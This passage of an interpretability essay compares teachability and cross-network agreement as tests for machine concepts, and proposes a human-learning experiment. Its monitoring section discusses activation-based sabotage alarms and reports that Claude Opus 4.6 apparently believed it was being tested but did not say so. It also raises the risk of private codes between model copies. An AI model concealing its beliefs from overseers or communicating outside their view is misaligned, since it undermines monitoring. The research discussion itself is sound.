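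Hewitt and colleagues tried the suggestion on the original model by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma named three ingredients and added "Repeat". The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they have similar effects on a model, but people see no relation between them.

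There is some evidence that not every odd request makes a model answer briefly. In another set of suggestions for the single-sentence word, asking for a "statement" answer took Gemma 86% of the way from its usual length to that of the one-sentence examples, and "declaration" took it 51% of the way, but "record" had no effect. Hewitt and colleagues describe the experiment with "lack" as informal, and testing many unrelated words would show more clearly how unusual that word's effect is.

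The words Gemma generates may also depend on how the experiment starts. Hewitt and colleagues gave each new word the numbers of an existing word, then adjusted them. A new word meaning "short" started from "accurate", and Gemma generated "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". One meaning "flattering" started from "single", and Gemma's list included "unmatched" and "unique". These look like synonyms of the starting words. Some still influenced Gemma when the researchers tested them separately, but their presence on the list does not show that Gemma generally associates uniqueness with flattery.

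Agreement between Gemma and Gemini is weak evidence that "lack" would work on language models in general. Google built Gemma from the same research and technology as Gemini, so the two models are closely related. It would be more surprising if the word also shortened the answers of models from other companies.

"Lack" is also something people can understand. A person who learns that these models give shorter answers when asked for a "lack" answer can use the word straight away. People might even guess the effect, since an answer that lacks things is likely to be short. They do not yet know why the models make this association or which other words the models treat the same way.

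### Artifacts and real patterns

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks how science should treat features that are useful to networks but that people can't interpret. These features may be real patterns that scientists could investigate, or they may be artifacts of the way networks process information.

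An artifact can still be informative. Buckner's example is lens flare, the bright spots that appear in a photograph when the sun shines into the lens. They come from the interaction between the light and the camera, even when the lens is undamaged. A viewer can mistake them for objects in the landscape, but one who knows how they form can use them to work out where the sun was.

A non-robust feature could likewise depend partly on the objects in the photographs and partly on how a network processes pixels. It could then be useful without corresponding to any single property of the objects. In that case, there may be no simple answer to whether it is an artifact or a real pattern. It would be more useful to know what produces the feature and when it stops working.

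Agreement between networks can't show what such a feature represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about the mind. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs, and also to horses in bad light. It could represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or represent "dog or horse in bad light" and always be right. How often the state occurs with each animal doesn't show which it represents. Landau and Keren conclude that convergence is compatible with the modest claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To find out what a structure represents, they recommend studying what it does for the network and how other parts use it.

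For example, a non-robust dog feature might respond to the texture of fur, to the grass people often photograph dogs on, or to the way a website compressed its dog pictures. Networks trained on those pictures could agree on the feature in all three cases. New photographs can help tell these cases apart. If the feature still identifies dogs photographed indoors and stored without compression, grass and compression are unlikely to explain it. Delavari and colleagues also tested their signs of male and female retinas on new images, and most of the signs failed one of the two checks.

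## Which test should decide, and for what purpose?

Researchers who prefer different tests often want different things from interpretability. Those who want to communicate with AI systems tend to care whether people can learn a concept, while those who want findings that other laboratories can reproduce tend to care whether the concept appears in other networks.

### The case for teaching

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that machines and people divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. One of their examples is a neuron in a language model that OpenAI called the "sentiment neuron" because it roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They would rather give the neuron's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in unknown ways.

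One proposal is to invent words for machine concepts. A good word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse, and its concept lies just beyond what the learner already knows. The word succeeds if people can use it to communicate something useful to the machine, and perhaps if the machine can use it to communicate with them. This favours the teaching test, because a word that nobody can learn to use fails even if many networks share its concept.

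As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues had the language model Gemma write several answers to each request and score them itself. They then added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, so that asking for a "good" answer in this new sense made Gemma more likely to write the kind it had scored highly. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for answers it wrote when asked to be "extremely good" in this sense, and 3.2 when asked to be "extremely not good". So the word captures something of Gemma's own standard. But they did not check whether people who had read such answers could predict Gemma's scores for new ones, as a teaching test would.

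Hewitt and colleagues reject the objection that the gap between people and machines will close by itself as models grow. They argue that people can't reason about adversarial examples, which will probably persist, and that superhuman systems will widen the gap because people don't yet know how to do what those systems do. The argument about superhuman systems is weakened by the fact that greater skill does not imply unfamiliar concepts. A chess program can beat people by calculating further with familiar ones.

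Another objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can express anything new. Hewitt and colleagues grant that such a description may exist, but say it would be too cumbersome to use. For example, without the word "house", nobody could easily form "houseboat". This argument explains why people would want a word for a concept they already understood, but not how they would come to understand it. Hewitt and colleagues also say that introducing new words does not establish whether an explanation reflects what the model does.

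### The case for consistency

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same features. Otherwise, one team can't check another's findings, and researchers have to reinterpret the features after each run. Features that recur across runs are also more credible when outsiders can't inspect the training data. A test of agreement between networks needs this consistency within each network, though the consistency alone doesn't show that different networks agree.

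To measure consistency, they pair the n features of one autoencoder with those of another, one to one, and average how well the partners' directions match:

consistency = (1/n) × max Σ |a·b| / (‖a‖‖b‖)

The sum is over pairs of directions a and b, and the maximum is over all possible pairings. The best type of autoencoder reached about 0.80 on Pythia 160M. Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of features recurred on the same model, but they counted features above a threshold instead of taking an average. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

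The two studies also disagree about autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active. Song and colleagues found them among the most consistent types, but Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent than the older type. Song and colleagues used smaller autoencoders and chose the settings that made each type most consistent, so consistency depends partly on how researchers tune the autoencoders.

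Common features recurred more reliably than rare ones, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most common group and 0.51 for the rarest. A rule that kept only consistent features would mostly discard rare ones, and a concept that people have missed may well be rare. Song and colleagues list rare but possibly critical features as a problem for future work.

Features that differ between runs can still be correct. In one experiment, Song and colleagues made artificial data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders that each had room for 160. The autoencoders matched the known features well, with a score of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. An autoencoder with more room than it needs can learn several good versions of one feature, and different runs can learn different versions.

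Some researchers reply that features only have to be useful, or that a focus on stability would hold back exploration. Song and colleagues accept that exploration can start from a single run, but argue convincingly that claims about safety or causes need a measured level of stability. Stability is not sufficient for such claims, though, because a shared artifact can be perfectly stable, and two teams can extract identical lists of features without knowing what any of the features mean.

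### Doubts about shared concepts

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Freiesleben and König (2023) doubt that networks learn human concepts and question whether people will ever understand those they do learn. They point out that some training methods deliberately stop networks from relying on single neurons, and that disabling a bird classifier's "wing" neuron may hardly change its answers. People share concepts partly because they need to communicate, but networks have usually been trained without that need. A network with a simple task can also use a shortcut instead of an abstract concept.

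The arguments about neurons are weaker against concept vectors, which can spread across many neurons. The argument about communication does not hold as a general rule, because McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in AlphaZero, even though nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. The argument about shortcuts is harder to dismiss, because a network that relies on a hospital's stamp has learned such a shortcut.

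The dispute also depends on what counts as a concept. Schut and colleagues made teachability part of their definition, which rules out unteachable concepts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead treat being understandable to people as a property that some concepts have and others may lack. This approach suits research on unfamiliar concepts better, because it leaves open whether people can learn them.

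Barez and colleagues are less clear about what counts as a feature. They say they use the word for any representation of a human-interpretable concept, but their formal definition requires only that a structure in the activations predict a concept and affect how the model expresses it. Under the first, narrower wording, a concept that only machines have could not have a feature. They acknowledge that most research covers concepts people readily understand, and that researchers have barely explored the others.

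### Four combinations

If teachability and agreement are separate properties, a concept can have either, both or neither. The table gives one candidate for each combination.

| | People can learn it | Nobody has shown that people can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Several networks share it | Go terms such as "cut", a move that separates two groups of stones | Faint patterns in images that help networks classify them |
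| Networks do not generally share it | The particular frequency that a network uses for addition on a clock face | A vision feature that picks out unrelated animals, tools, people and food |

The evidence is best for the Go terms. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used comments on 10,000 games to train simple decoders, which could predict human Go terms from the activations of two networks with different designs and training methods. People already teach these terms to one another. However, the researchers started with human vocabulary, so they could not have found concepts that people lacked. The decoders also show only that the activations contain this information, not that the networks use it.

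There is also good evidence for the frequency, which varies between training runs. Anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow how it produces the answer, although no one seems to have run a formal teaching test.

The cases in the right-hand column are much less certain. Nobody has seriously tried to teach people the faint image patterns. The people who rated the vision feature saw no pattern in its photographs, but they had little time to look. A failed lesson may only mean that the lesson was bad, so no experiment can place a case in that column as firmly as in the other one.

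AlphaZero's new chess concepts cannot yet be placed in the table. The grandmasters' results give some evidence that people can learn them, but Schut and colleagues took them all from one system. No one appears to have published a search for them in an independent engine such as Leela Chess Zero.

The most closely related papers address other questions. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (the study of Leela's plans) found Leela's own features, including ones that seem to represent protected pieces and threats by rooks. It also compared features across four stages of a ten-layer Leela network, but these stages are not independent networks. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites the AlphaZero concepts as earlier work on machine-specific knowledge. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 172 concepts that people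 had already defined to examine Maia-2, a chess network that simulates players of different strengths.

A first check would be easy because the grandmasters' puzzles are public. Researchers could see whether Leela also provokes the pawn to h6 and then finds the queen sacrifice. If it did neither, the concept might be peculiar to AlphaZero. If it did both, researchers would still have to look inside Leela for a matching direction. They would need more examples from AlphaZero to do this, because there are too few published puzzles for each concept to identify one direction across thousands of numbers.

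### What each purpose requires

A good explanation for one purpose can be useless for another. Freiesleben and König give the example of counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a system's decision about them. Learning that being younger would have helped is no use to someone who wants a better result next time, but someone who suspects discrimination needs to know it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similarly practical shift by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards solving specific problems and measuring progress with experiments.

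Suppose a doctor wants to know why a network rated a tumour as dangerous. The explanation has to name something the network used, and showing that requires intervening on the network, which neither test does. Even a successful intervention may reveal only part of what the network used. Barez and colleagues note that a direction that controls whether a language model refuses requests need not be the only way the model represents refusal. Agreement with other networks matters little here, because the rating may come from a quirk of this network. Once there is an explanation, a teaching test can check whether the doctor has understood it.

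The teaching test is essential if the purpose is to extend human knowledge, since knowledge that nobody can acquire does not extend what people know. But what is taught must also be checked against the world, or people could learn a network's mistakes, such as KataGo's about rings of stones. Agreement between networks can help researchers decide what to teach, once they have ruled out shared artifacts.

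A researcher may instead want to move a tool, such as a detector for false statements, from one model to another. Agreement is then more relevant than teachability, and people don't have to understand the concept. Freiesleben and König argue more generally that not every use of explanation methods calls for human studies. The deciding test, though, is whether the tool works on the second model. Usama and Chang's decoder, for example, was of little use on other language models.

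### Monitoring

Monitoring has become more urgent because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to fully explain networks to work that could improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read a model's activations could catch problems that don't show in its text.

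An automatic alarm does not need a concept that passes either test. It could rely on a direction that occurs in only one model and that nobody understands, as long as it catches most bad behaviour and raises few false alarms on new cases. Researchers would have to measure its detection and false-alarm rates again after an update to the model.

People need to understand what set off an alarm when they decide how to respond to it. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves sabotage, and an alarm catches 90% of those sessions but also goes off in 1% of harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 112 will be real. Someone has to work out which one, and a score alone, from a direction whose meaning is unknown, gives them nothing to investigate. Lindsey notes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

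Natural language autoencoders try to provide that information in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in text and another copy to rebuild the activation from the text. When they used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

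The copy that rebuilds the activation from the description is a kind of machine student. Because the two copies train together, they could develop a private code, as Milli and colleagues' networks did. A good reconstruction therefore does not prove that people would understand the description the same way that copy does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. Researchers could also run a teaching test by giving people the descriptions and asking them to predict what the model will do next.

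### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured how widely networks share each of several unfamiliar concepts and then taught those concepts to people. Such an experiment would show whether agreement between networks predicts how well people learn a concept.

Delavari and colleagues' task of telling male retinas from female ones would suit this experiment well, because it would not depend on a few experts. Researchers could train networks with different designs, including some with other training goals, on images from different hospitals. They would then extract concepts from each network several times and give every concept a universality score.

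From these they would choose concepts spread evenly across the range of scores. Shared and unshared concepts should be equally repeatable within their own networks. They should also be equally common in the images, because Song and colleagues' results suggest that common features are easier to find again. Interventions should confirm that the networks use each concept. A few random directions should go through the same procedure for comparison.

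Each participant would study positive and negative examples of one concept, then take tests on that concept and on an unrelated one. The people who had studied concept A would be the comparison group for concept B, and vice versa. In every test item, participants would see two eyes and choose which is male, using pairs in which the concept strongly affects the network's answer. They would be scored on how often they matched the network, and the researchers would check separately whether those answers were true. Half of the items should be diagnostic, meaning that the concept and a likely substitute rule favour different eyes.

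To estimate how many answers each group needs, let p₁ be the expected share correct after an unrelated lesson, p₂ the share after the real lesson, and p̄ their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number is

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

n is 74 for a difference as large as the grandmasters' rise from 25% to 47%. The chess study had 52 answers before the lesson and 51 after it, all from the same four people.

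Answers from one person tend to be similar, so they give less information than the same number of answers from different people. If each person gives 12 answers with a correlation of 0.1 between them, a study needs 1 + 11 × 0.1, or 2.1, times as many answers as it would if each came from a different person. The following figures are calculations for this design, not results from the studies.

| Expected scores, unrelated lesson and real lesson | Independent answers per group | People per group, with 12 answers each |
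|---|---|---|
| 25% and 47%, as in the chess study | 74 | 13 |
| 36% and 47%, if half of the chess gain came from practice | 314 | 55 |
| 52% and 66%, as in the retinal study | 193 | 34 |

These numbers are for one concept. To test whether universality predicts learning, the researchers would also need about 30 concepts to detect a correlation of 0.5 with the same reliability, or about 85 to detect a correlation of 0.3. Both are minimums, because noise in each concept's score would weaken the measured correlation. Thirty concepts with 34 learners each would require 1,020 people, slightly fewer than Brinkmann and colleagues recruited for the reward network experiment.

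A clear positive correlation would be the first direct evidence that agreement between networks predicts which new concepts people can learn. Researchers could then use agreement to choose which concepts to teach, at least for similar images. They would still have to test whether people can learn those concepts, because a correlation of 0.5, for example, would explain only a quarter of the variance in how well people learn them.

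If the study was large enough and found almost no correlation between agreement and teachability, agreement would be a poor way to choose lessons, and a concept's usefulness might be a better guide. The result would also support Pierucci and colleagues' view that whether a concept recurs across networks is separate from whether it is accessible to people. A negative correlation would mean that selecting for agreement tends to discard the concepts people learn most easily.

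The diagnostic items could change any of these conclusions. If people did well on widely shared concepts overall but scored below chance on the diagnostic items, they would have learned substitute rules, and agreement between networks would predict only which concepts have an easy substitute. If people did as well on random directions as on real concepts, we could learn little about the networks from the scores.

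Learners might fail to learn some widely shared concepts even though the networks clearly used them. Those concepts would be the best candidates so far for the top right of the table. Researchers should try longer lessons, explanations in words and other learners before calling any of these concepts unteachable.
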